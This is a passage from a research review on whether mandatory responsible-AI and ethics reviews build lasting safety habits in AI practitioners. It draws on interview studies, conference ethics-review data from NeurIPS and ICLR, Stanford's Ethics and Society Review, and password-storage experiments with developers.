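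Practice has also become more regular. In the early studies, developers discovered biases by accident or looked for them after a public embarrassment. Since 2023, more developers have described standard procedures. Voria and colleagues found that fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where the company helped them learn the testing tools. Of the findings in the 161 studies, this comes closest to the lasting habit a company might hope a review creates. It also fits the research on habit formation, since a developer who tests every new model gets far more repetitions than one who fills in a quarterly assessment. It is not known what would happen if the company withdrew its support.

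In a 2024 study, Madaio and colleagues observed data scientists and product managers rewriting the items on fairness checklists to suit their own projects. Earlier researchers had found that few people used such checklists in their daily work. Kelman regarded flexible behaviour as a sign of internalisation, but people also rewrite checklists to make them shorter. Some practitioners have kept up the laborious work of documentation because good documentation is now one of their performance targets. In self-determination theory, this is external regulation, and the effort should drop when the target is removed.

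Rules seem to have directed practitioners' attention to responsible AI (RAI). Practitioners in Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and several other European countries often traced their knowledge of RAI, especially of privacy and security, to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Privacy came first in all four studies that compared how practitioners ranked RAI concerns, while the positions of fairness and transparency varied. Some interviewees elsewhere said they first realised that RAI mattered when their employer introduced a policy on it. Voluntary guidance may direct attention as well, since Australian practitioners pointed to their government's voluntary AI ethics principles.

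### Support that lags behind

More than 120 of the 161 studies, from the earliest to the latest, mention that companies give responsible AI (RAI) work lower priority than other AI development. Interviewers in this field often ask what gets in the way of RAI work, which must account for some of the agreement, but it is less likely to account for the details practitioners give. They describe evaluating systems for bias on the product team's timetable, with time only for a superficial check. Many said they feared their own procedures were turning into "check-the-box" exercises, and they blamed the shortage of time and staff more than the procedures themselves.

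A few researchers studied finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied. Companies there had often made fairness testing a formal requirement, but they rarely assigned people with the right skills or gave them systematic support, and the testing stayed improvised. These cases suggest that a requirement can't make testing routine, let alone make engineers more safety-minded, unless companies also provide staff and time.

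Studies report a lack of knowledge almost as often as a lack of support. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. In another study, some tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, although a model can often infer sex from the remaining data. Developers could make a habit of either procedure without making their systems fairer.

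The shortage of support also affects who does responsible AI work. Practitioners in several studies said that colleagues avoid it and choose projects with more resources. Over time, this would leave a small group of committed people doing the reviews while everyone else became less involved. An interviewer who met only the committed group would get too favorable an impression of the company.

### Twenty-two hours inside one organisation

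Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, worked with a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI (RAI) processes. Between April and November 2023 they sat in on three meetings of the governance team that designed these processes and on eight project meetings. They also watched four sessions in which a member of the governance team worked one-to-one with a data scientist, bringing the total to about 22 hours of observation. They interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists, and talked informally with developers.

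They distinguish champions, who promote responsible AI unprompted, from non-champions, who have no prior motive to do so. The governance team consisted of champions. Its members wrote templates with step-by-step instructions, explained the purpose of the process, ran training, monitored progress and encouraged data scientists to reflect on risks.

The data scientists did the minimum. One of them skipped the fairness and validation sections of a system design template and completed only the part about data sources, which helped with her immediate task. Another team filled in its templates after the fact, purely to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up once in the project meetings, in passing. When the researchers asked directly about possible concerns, a data scientist immediately answered that the project had none.

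People usually take more care when someone is watching, so the observers' presence is unlikely to explain this lack of effort. However, they could have missed things because they attended only meetings and working sessions. They would not have seen a data scientist thinking about harms alone at her desk. The organisation did not let them make recordings, so they relied on their notes. They had also come to help the governance team, which may have inclined them to see the problem as its members did.

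The study is an imperfect test of mandatory review because the templates were only partly compulsory. Data scientists completed some tasks when their managers asked, but otherwise largely ignored the assessment templates. One developer said she would use the templates only if the organisation mandated them. A real mandate might have led her to think about harms, or only to type "none" in every box. The study does suggest that good templates and patient coaching are not enough to win people over. Nahar and colleagues gave up on refining the templates and tested whether vivid stories of harm would engage non-champions better.

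### Engineers who see the risks but feel unable to act

Interviewers at the University of Manchester heard a very different account from AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins, 2026) reports that every participant, whatever their experience or type of employer, fitted a pattern of "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers recognised harms and often wanted to prevent them, but could not influence what happened.

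Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins give five reasons. Some engineers work on a part of the system so far from its users that responsibility gets lost. Companies rely on tools and checkboxes to handle ethical questions. Leaders reward speed above rigour. Commercial pressure weakens people's ethical motivation over the years. Finally, companies ask engineers to make ethical judgements they have no training for.

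The checkboxes matter most for safety reviews. On this account, a completed form can displace concern because the company treats it as proof that somebody has dealt with the problem. One participant thought all of the concerns were valid but said that "none of them get raised".

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that many interviewees could describe specific safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to. Vlasceanu, who led the study, says in it that raising concerns "costs you professionally". The announcement doesn't give the number of participants, so a pattern that held for all of them might rest on eight people or eighty. The researchers plan a larger survey.

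They also conclude that training individual engineers harder will make no difference, which interviews can't fully support. Nobody in the study received extra training, and one of the five barriers is a lack of training. Their argument would be more persuasive if they claimed only that training achieves little while the other four barriers remain. An engineer who did nothing about a risk also has an obvious motive to blame her company, and an interviewer has no easy way to check whether she tried.

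### Whether both accounts can be right

The Manchester engineers cared but felt powerless, while the data scientists whom Nahar and colleagues observed hardly seemed to care. The two groups may be different kinds of people, and a large company could easily employ both. Someone who agrees to an in-depth interview about ethics is probably interested in ethics, whereas Nahar and colleagues saw whoever was working on the projects they visited.

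The Manchester engineers were also talking about general problems, such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that are difficult to explain, whereas the data scientist who saw no concerns was answering a question about one project. Someone can believe that AI is risky and still think their own model is harmless. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage encourages this, because it presents algorithmic harm mainly as a matter of race and gender. People whose projects involve neither may overlook risks to privacy or safety.

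An engineer might even give the dismissive answer because she feels powerless, if her earlier reports changed nothing. Raising concerns creates extra work for her shortly before a deadline she has no authority to move. Answering "none" avoids that work, and after enough repetitions she may come to believe it. The Manchester finding that commercial pressure reduces motivation over time is consistent with this, although the evidence for it is people's recollections.

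A company could test which explanation matters more by giving randomly chosen teams working hours for hazard analysis and the right to postpone a launch, without changing the training or the templates. If lack of power is the main obstacle, those teams should report more hazards. If lack of interest is the obstacle, they will spend the extra hours on the product. The governance team that Nahar and colleagues observed instead added coaching and templates while client deadlines still took priority, and both explanations predict that this would fail.

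### Who is supposed to act

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers what ethical concerns they had and what they felt able to do about them. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) reports that these engineers saw product managers, who set a software team's priorities, as decision-makers they first had to convince.

Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and found that some thought other teams were taking care of safety. One, describing the many teams that handle a product before it reaches the market, said "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Smith and colleagues conclude that product managers see themselves as upholding standards set by senior leaders, and don't feel they have the authority to stop a product on their own. If engineers wait for product managers and product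 managers wait for leaders or a compliance team, a hazard can pass through several reviews without anyone taking responsibility for it.

The interviews also show that speaking up can hurt a person's career. One product manager complained that promotions depend on shipping products, so a person whose launch is blocked loses out. Even staff whose job is ethics are at risk, though they have more protection than engineers without that job title. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 such staff for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and concluded that those who raise ethical issues take on great personal risk, especially if they come from marginalised backgrounds.

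Companies can reward people for finding hazards, though examples are rare. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, spoke to someone who had worked at a company where employees could submit papers on possible failures. Employees received a bonus if a failure they had described later happened. Such a scheme doesn't reward people for padding their submissions with trivial entries, but it also pays no bonus for a warning that prevents the failure.

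Smith and colleagues followed their interviews with an online survey of 303 people in product management roles, mostly in the United States and Britain. About 77% said that they or their team found it unclear what responsible use of generative AI looks like. Roughly 80% reported at least one responsible practice. Protecting private data was the most common, at 47%, while 25% had audited their AI tools and 14% had done adversarial testing (red-teaming). Practices that one person can carry out cheaply were generally more common than those that need a team and a budget.

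Respondents whose company had a policy on generative AI were more likely to report every practice in the survey. After adjusting for company size and industry, Smith and colleagues found that these respondents had 14.4 times the odds of reporting adversarial testing. They describe this as making the practice up to fourteen times more likely, but odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 3% of people without a policy did adversarial testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would imply about 31% among people with one, or ten times as many. Treating odds as likelihood exaggerates the difference more when a practice is common. For example, quadrupling the odds raises 40% to 73%, which is less than double.

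Even the corrected figures don't show that policies change people, because each respondent reported the policy and the practice at the same time. Someone who does adversarial testing is more likely to know that a policy exists, and careful people may prefer to work for companies that have one. The results for incentives are more suggestive. Clear incentives were associated with audits and adversarial testing, but had no statistically significant link to protecting privacy or being transparent about data and models. People may do those two things without a reward because they care about them, or because the two take so little effort.

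People who deal with compliance more broadly are no more confident in it. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom, recruited through the researchers' own networks. They worked in fields such as cyber security, data analytics and marketing, and none was a machine-learning engineer. Thirteen described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering risk. Eleven said that compliance relied too much on good faith and assumptions, and ten said that they had to trust blindly that outside suppliers complied. Meyer and Rowan predicted that managers would rely on good faith in this way to keep formal procedures separate from the real work.

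Two participants, both in IT infrastructure or cyber security, said that auditors face financial pressure to sign off, though two is far too few to estimate how often this happens. Engineers who notice that an auditor under such pressure passed something that was not ready may conclude that the audit is a formality. Seven participants nevertheless thought that fines and orders to stop an activity help at least somewhat to keep companies compliant.

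### The precedent of privacy law

Companies were appointing privacy officers and carrying out privacy assessments years before they had AI reviews, so the record on privacy is longer. Two well-known studies of how privacy law works inside companies seem to contradict each other.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed chief privacy officers in the United States and four European countries for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). The officers at leading American and German companies described privacy as part of ordinary business decisions. They had access to senior managers and had spread responsibility for privacy through business units, so that people could raise privacy issues while a product was still being designed. American law was vague about what companies had to do. Bamberger and Mulligan argued that this helped, because an active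 regulator could punish practices that no rule had listed, so companies needed someone senior to anticipate what the regulator might do. Edelman's work on civil rights law suggests that vagueness encourages symbolic compliance, but she was describing laws with weak enforcement.

For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the law professor Ari Waldman interviewed engineers and other technologists. They described privacy narrowly, often as a matter of security or of giving users a notice, and it barely entered into their design work. Deng and colleagues cite Waldman as finding the same pattern in privacy that Edelman found in employment, and they think it may already be emerging in responsible AI.

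The two studies differ mainly because the researchers interviewed different people. Privacy officers know what the company has set up, while engineers know how much of it reaches them, so their accounts can differ and still be true. If a trained specialist sits in every business unit, the officer can fairly call privacy embedded, and the engineers may leave the subject to the specialist. Bamberger and Mulligan also sought out officers with a reputation as leaders in the field, whose companies were probably better than average at privacy.

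The governance team at the organisation that Nahar and colleagues visited could have given an interviewer an accurate and impressive account of its templates, training and one-to-one coaching. The researchers learned how little of this had taken hold only by talking to the data scientists and watching them. For the same reason, evidence about safety reviews deserves caution when it comes from the people who run them.

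Waldman's interviews took place before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, so they don't show how engineers respond to a stricter law with large fines. Under that law, practitioners learned that privacy mattered much faster than they learned how to protect it. The European practitioners in the review by Deng and colleagues clearly knew of the law and put privacy high among their concerns. Yet in 2023 Sarathy and colleagues still found that practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can single out an individual.

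### The people who don't take part

Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people for their study of hazard analysis, but only eight had taken part by the time it was published. The researchers had expected more because they had personal connections to the people they approached. Two of the eight wanted to see the questions in advance to make sure they had approval to discuss the subject. The researchers thought liability was part of the reason, since a person who describes a known risk may create evidence against an employer.

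Interviewees told Martelaro and colleagues that the same fear of being blamed later had discouraged some organisations from looking for hazards at all. The interviewees also said that formal hazard analysis happens mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance, where companies have to comply with standards. So a requirement can get the analysis done where fear of liability would otherwise prevent it, regardless of how it affects the analysts' attitudes.

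The people missing from these studies could skew the evidence in either direction. Nahar and colleagues point out that motivated practitioners are more likely to volunteer for studies of responsible AI tools, which would make engineers look more committed than they are. But people with a grievance about their company's reviews may also be more willing to spend an hour discussing them than people who are content. Interviewing the same people repeatedly, as Vaast did, would at least show whether individuals change, but few researchers have done this.

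The largest gap in the research is at the companies where the new safety laws apply most directly. Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed concern older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that classify or predict. They call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may create different problems. Engineers who help train frontier models also get little feedback about the rare, delayed harms that concern Manheim, whereas a developer who tests a hiring model for bias can see the result the same afternoon and correct it. Even if fairness testing has become habitual for some developers, that is weak evidence that reviews of catastrophic risks would have the same effect on frontier-model engineers.

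## Follow-up studies of AI researchers who had to pass ethics review

Since 2020, some university researchers who build AI systems have had to go through an ethics review to get a grant or publish a paper. Outsiders can check what these researchers did afterwards because their papers are public, as are the reviews at one large conference. Such checks are rarely possible inside a company. The reviews cover harms such as bias, privacy violations and misuse, and they take place before a project is funded, when researchers submit a paper, or after the work is finished.

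### Before the money arrives

American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), which protect people who take part in experiments. Under federal rules, these boards should not weigh the long-range effects of applying research, so most AI projects fall outside their scope. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how Stanford tried to fill this gap with an Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who apply for grants from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI can't receive the money until they complete the review.

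Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal. They first describe the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Then they set out principles for reducing those risks and the design decisions that follow from them. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund and passes them to a panel of academics from fields including computer science, philosophy and anthropology. At least two panellists comment on each proposal. The panel either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once.

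One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work. It foresaw that oppressive employers could use the sensors for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting and a written reply, the team committed to explaining its privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond, and eventually supported every one. Panellists raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned on 26 of the 35 seed projects.

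In early versions of the process, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Bernstein and colleagues added the section on design decisions to stop this. If people come to believe what they write, the new section may have changed researchers' attitudes as well as their statements.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a follow-up survey. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. Counting everyone who didn't answer as a no would lower the share to about 38%, and counting them all as a yes would raise it to about 72%.

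All the respondents were willing to submit to the review again, but 37% of those whose proposals had passed without a further response would do so only if required. Everyone who had been through extra rounds would do it voluntarily. This is the opposite of what one would expect if demanding reviews made researchers resentful, but at most ten seed projects went through extra rounds.

Interviews with 16 researchers produced more modest results than the survey. Four could name a concrete change to their project, and two of those described a significant one. An engineer, for instance, was thinking of making privacy the project's leading research question. Six others were too early in their projects to name a change but expected one. Five saw no effect on their design, and the remaining researcher had already collected the data that concerned the panel.

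Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure anyone's attitudes or behaviour before the review. They also report that a few participants applied to the programme because it included the review, which is a selection effect. Even a candid respondent may not know what she would have done without the panel. One engineer said that the team spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology because "We don't want to be embarrassed". In self-determination theory, acting to avoid embarrassment is introjected regulation, and it might last only as long as someone will read the statement. A medical researcher, by contrast, said that the review had "started that spark in me".

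No later evaluation seems to have shown which response is more typical. In a letter to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the review had covered over 160 proposals and more than 250 researchers. The letter's signatories, who include the people who run the review, wrote that the review was "potentially leaving a lasting impact" on how teams approach research, but gave no measurements.

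The best example from the review's organisers is a team that planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. An example in the statement template led the researchers to realise that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. When the panel asked for stronger protections, they consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily went back to the panel for more help. They did more than the review required, but this is only one case that the organisers chose.

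The organisers already record which risks appear in each proposal. They could compare first drafts from returning applicants with those from newcomers to see whether people learn to spot more hazards. To find out whether researchers keep their promises, the organisers would need to follow the projects. In 2021 they were arranging to ask for updates in grantees' annual reports. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call for proposals still requires the review. The contents it lists for the final report include findings, future plans and publications, but not promised safeguards.

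### A statement with every paper

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required authors to include a section on the positive and negative broader impacts of their work. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) explain in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that reviewers could flag ethical concerns, but the organisers would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement. Of more than 9,000 submissions, only thirteen flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers, so a careless statement carried little risk for nearly all authors. The conference rejected four of the thirteen and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

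About 9% of submissions had no broader impact statement, and most of the others had one of roughly 100 words, according to the organisers' figures in Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Accepted papers had to include a statement, even if the submitted version had not.

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. About 84% of the submitters wrote the broader impact statement with their co-authors and no outside help. The vast majority spent less than two hours on it, and almost half found it easy. Some who found it difficult worked on theory and thought any prediction about the uses of their work would be speculation.

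More than three-quarters of the submitters believed reviewers had ignored the statements, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how anyone would judge them. Most of those who spent less than an hour on their statements had their papers accepted. Submitters could reasonably conclude that effort on the statements made no difference.

Respondents disagreed about the exercise. Some valued it because it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another expected the statements to become a formality once authors could copy ideas from previous years. Abuhamad and Rheault recruited people through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media, so people with strong views on either side may be overrepresented.

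### When the statement became optional

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains that authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. Everyone submitting a paper instead had to complete a checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and negative societal impact. They could answer "no" to some questions without being rejected for it, and could discuss impacts anywhere in the paper.

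The change made it possible to test whether researchers would keep discussing impact. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched all the accepted papers from 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact". They found a discussion of impact in 768 papers, or 32.9%, whereas every accepted paper had needed one a year earlier. The discussions in the main text were only a little shorter, with a median of 113 words compared with 136.

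The true share could be higher, because a search for fixed phrases can miss discussions that are worded differently. To check, Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion of impact. But if 22% of those 1,566 papers had discussed impact, a random dozen would still include none that did about 5% of the time. In that case, up to 48% of all accepted papers would have discussed impact.

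It is also hard to say how many of these authors were acting without pressure. The checklist still had a question about negative impacts, and Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) note in *AI Ethics Statements* that the conference's guidance still implied that authors should discuss them. Some ethics reviewers complained when authors did not. But the discussion now counted towards the page limit, so including it left less room for other content, although the organisers had added a page. The authors in 2021 were also not all the same people as in 2020. Most papers no longer had the discussion once it became optional, but the remaining third doesn't show that the requirement had created a habit in a third of researchers.

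Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of the discussions. Authors often blamed possible harm on malicious users or biased data, or left prevention to practitioners and future researchers. Only 26 of the 231 discussions included a proposal for reducing an identified harm, and five described one that the authors had put into practice. If the sample is typical, fewer than 1% of all accepted papers that year both discussed a negative impact and reported doing something about it.

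The checklist is still in use. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) answers "Yes" to the question about impacts and refers to a detailed statement in an appendix. It justifies its answer on research ethics with a single sentence affirming that the project followed the conference's code. Such answers don't show whether the checklist changed the project or the authors filled it in at the end.

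### Doing what the checklist asks

*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examines NeurIPS papers whose authors had hired online workers to label data or judge a system's outputs. The conference's 2021 checklist asked authors for the workers' estimated hourly wage, and the share of these papers that disclosed payment rose from 12% in 2020 to 54% in 2021. ICLR, another leading conference, asked for fewer disclosures, and the share there was 13% in 2021 and 21% in 2022, so a trend across the field can't explain most of the increase at NeurIPS.

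Other disclosures hardly changed. The share of NeurIPS papers that described the workers' demographics went from 12% to 10%. Mentions of workers' consent rose from three papers out of 34 to eight out of 48, which could easily be chance. The checklist asked about IRB approval, but only "if applicable", and the share of papers mentioning it stayed at 18% to 19%. Authors seem to have answered the specific question about pay without becoming more forthcoming about how they treated workers in general, and the wages they disclosed could still be too low.

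Research on reproducibility checklists shows how easily people can credit a requirement with a change that was already happening. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. They looked for seven kinds of information that help other scientists repeat an experiment, such as code. The share of experimental papers with public code rose from 13% to 69%. During that decade, four of the conferences introduced reproducibility checklists and the fifth encouraged an optional statement.

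If the checklists had caused the improvement, the seven measures should have risen faster after each conference introduced its checklist. They did so in only 15 of the 35 combinations of measure and conference, slightly fewer than chance would produce. The improvement had begun earlier, as part of a broader movement towards open science. This test is somewhat biased against finding an effect, because measures that are already high have less room to rise. By 2024, for example, 91% of papers used open datasets.

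The main exception was the reporting of hardware. The share of NeurIPS papers that specified the computers used had been rising by 0.8 percentage points a year, and it rose by 11.7 points after the conference introduced the checklist. Stating the hardware takes a sentence or two and, like stating a wage, requires no change to the research.

### After the work is done

Reviewers at ICLR can flag a paper for ethical concerns. The conference publishes rejected papers with their reviews, so researchers can see what authors do with a flagged project once those reviewers no longer have power over it. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues did this in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), using papers submitted up to 2026.

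Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. Of these, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or co-authors before resubmitting it, so the researchers searched a database of publications for likely later versions and read the closest matches by hand. They identified 446 resubmissions and, for each one, compared the part of the original that the reviewer had criticised with the same part of the later version.

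| What changed in the later version | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or evaluations | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, the authors did not change the criticised research. In the other 17%, they made changes such as adding safety evaluations, removing information that identified people, or obtaining consent.

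To learn why, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 cases, chosen to include different outcomes. While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions. After a rejection, many of those concessions disappeared from the next version. Kelman saw something similar in students who agreed with a powerful speaker only when he was monitoring them. Liu and colleagues had found that authors at NeurIPS in 2021 who replied to ethics reviewers' suggestions were always open to adopting at least some of them, but the ICLR histories give reason to doubt that authors always keep such promises.

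Insincerity isn't the only possible explanation. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical problems. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper its highest score. Authors who want their next submission to succeed therefore have good reason to fix the technical problems first.

Nishi and colleagues also invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three agreed. One said that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared the outcome to a coin flip. The third found several concerns fair but considered the main criticism to be about presentation. That researcher's team cut the disputed material, rewrote its introduction and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling, but didn't see the review as a reason to change the direction of its research.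 Three people are too few to show how common this attitude is.

The 17% could overestimate the flags' influence, because authors may have added a safety evaluation for their own reasons. Nishi and colleagues didn't compare flagged papers with unflagged ones to see how often this happens, and in six of the 25 histories, the authors were already following good practice before the flag. The 17% could also be an underestimate, because some flags were probably mistaken and called for no change. The researchers found no later version of about three-quarters of the rejected or withdrawn papers. If some authors abandoned a project because of the flag, this method would miss the review's strongest effect.

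### Timing and the four tests

Stanford's 58% and ICLR's 17% measure different things, so the gap between them is weak evidence that early review works better. Stanford's figure is based on what successful grant applicants said about themselves, and ICLR's on what outsiders could find in rejected papers. When Stanford's interviewers asked for concrete changes, only four of 16 people could name one, which is much closer to the ICLR result. Better evidence on timing comes from the Stanford researcher who might have changed the project if the data had not already been collected.

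| Review | When it happens | Which tests of disposition the evidence addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Before funding | None directly, only what researchers say they would do without a requirement |
| NeurIPS impact statement | At submission | Whether the behaviour outlasts the requirement, though the checklist still asks about impacts |
| ICLR ethics flags | After the work is done | Whether authors act once the reviewers who objected are gone, and whether they accept the cost of redoing research |

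None of these studies follows researchers to a new project that nobody reviews, which would be the clearest test of spillover. The closest evidence comes from the NeurIPS papers on hired workers, where a question about pay had little effect on what else a paper disclosed. The ICLR authors knew that new reviewers would read the next version and might raise the same concern, so they weren't unobserved either.

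### From academics to company engineers

Academics can avoid a reviewer more easily than engineers can. Researchers can send a rejected paper to another conference, where no one has to know it was flagged, and a Stanford professor can look for a different funder. An engineer can't take a blocked product to another company's safety team, and the same reviewer may well see the next version. Company reviewers should therefore find it easier to get real changes to a product, whether or not the engineers agree with them.

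Academics also have more control over their work than engineers do. Many of the engineers interviewed in Manchester said that they saw risks but lacked the power to act. Most ICLR authors could have changed their own methods, though it would have taken some time and money, yet in 83% of the resubmissions they had not changed the criticised research. This suggests that more authority alone would not be enough to make engineers act on a reviewer's concern. But engineers may have stronger reasons to care about a hazard, since they are more likely than academics to hear from the people it harms.

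Some of the people in these studies work for companies. Coakley and colleagues found no systematic difference in how well papers with and without an industry author documented their experiments. But they suspect that the industry researchers who still publish at these conferences do essentially academic work, so coworkers who build products may respond to a requirement quite differently.

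## Controlled experiments on scrutiny, prompting and engagement

Random assignment removes most selection effects, but researchers have rarely used it with people who build AI systems. This section draws on one experiment with AI practitioners, several that gave software developers password-storage tasks, and older work on how people respond to scrutiny, control and fines.

### Security that appears only on request

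Password storage is a good test of a safety habit because the danger is well known and the precaution takes a few lines of code. A careful developer adds a random string, called a salt, to the password and saves only a hash of the result. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. A thief who copies the database then gets hashes instead of passwords.

*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) reports an experiment in which 20 computer science students wrote the registration code for a university social network. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) extended the experiment to 40 students. Half were told to store passwords securely, while the other half's instructions did not mention security. Of the 28 students who produced nothing secure, 15 said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer.

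To test this excuse, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up. They hired 43 freelance developers through an online marketplace to finish the registration code for a photo-sharing site, and asked about half of them to store passwords securely. The comparison excludes one developer who had guessed that the job was part of a study.

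Yardim, Serafini and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with 80 freelancers (*The AI tool can't make it any worse*, 2026). The freelancers could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and knew they were taking part in research. In the table, a first submission counts as secure if it used any hash function, even an outdated one.

| Participants | Secure when nobody mentioned security | Secure when the instructions asked for it |
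|---|---|---|
| Students, 2017–18 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers hired by a supposed start-up, 2019 | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers with access to AI assistants, 2024 | 6 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

When the job description left security out, a paying client made little difference, and neither did AI assistants. Yardim and colleagues told half of their freelancers to use an AI tool. Among freelancers whose instructions didn't mention security, 2 of the 20 told to use AI hashed the passwords, compared with 4 of the 20 who weren't. In their smaller laboratory study with students, ChatGPT recommended a secure hash function to one participant, who adopted every other suggestion in the answer but left that one out. Newer assistants may well hash passwords without being asked, but the secure code would then come from the tool and wouldn't be evidence of the developer's habits.

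Most of the freelancers who left out security were able to add it when asked. In 2019, 18 of them submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, and the supposed client then asked whether they could also store them securely. Twelve added a hash. The other six used reversible methods, such as an encoding that makes a password unreadable at a glance but that anyone can undo. Half of the 18 took little more than three hours. One called the job "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes, though with an outdated function, and another asked for an extra €20.

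A late request for security can work about as well as an early one. Yardim and colleagues scored each solution from 0 to 7. Freelancers who started with no special instructions averaged 5.2 after answering a later request for security, while those who knew about it from the start averaged 4.0 on their first attempt. Those who started with only the instruction to use AI ended at 3.4. A reviewer who catches a known flaw just before release may therefore still get it fixed well, even if the developer would never have fixed it unprompted.

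The experiments also show that developers' accounts of their own habits are unreliable. Of the 40 freelancers whom Yardim and colleagues had asked for security, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely anyway. Only six of the 40 who had not been asked stored them securely, although the two groups should have been similar because the researchers had assigned the instructions at random. In the 2019 experiment, 14 of the 30 who said they always store passwords securely had just submitted something insecure. The Stanford grantees who said they would go through ethics review voluntarily may also have been sincere but wrong about what they would do.

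Naiakshina and colleagues found no significant link between having stored passwords before and storing them securely in the study, although their sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Repeating a task without a precaution gives people practice in leaving it out. Ten of the freelancers said the client should state any security requirement in the task description, which suggests they saw security as the client's responsibility.

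Some of the gap in 2019 may come from selection. At the lower fee of €100, 11 of 31 developers accepted the job when its description mentioned security, compared with 12 of 18 when it didn't. Developers who doubted their ability may have turned down the job that mentioned security. But the gap was just as wide in 2024, when freelancers signed up before they learned their instructions, so selection can't be the main explanation.

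None of these researchers hired the same developers again. A second job that did not mention security could have shown whether one request carries over to the next project. The experiments show that developers seldom take this precaution without a requirement, and that a requirement makes most of them take it. They do not show whether years of such requirements would create a habit.

### Vivid stories of harm

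Nahar and colleagues, having seen data scientists do the minimum with templates, tested whether stories could make practitioners take them seriously.

The researchers built software that uses a language model to write short stories in which the participant's own AI system causes harm. It selects for stories that are concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. In one example, a building's maintenance system begins to delay repairs to the accessibility lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift breaks down during a shareholder meeting and traps the one employee who depends on it. For comparison, the researchers had the same model write plain stories of about the same length from a single prompt.

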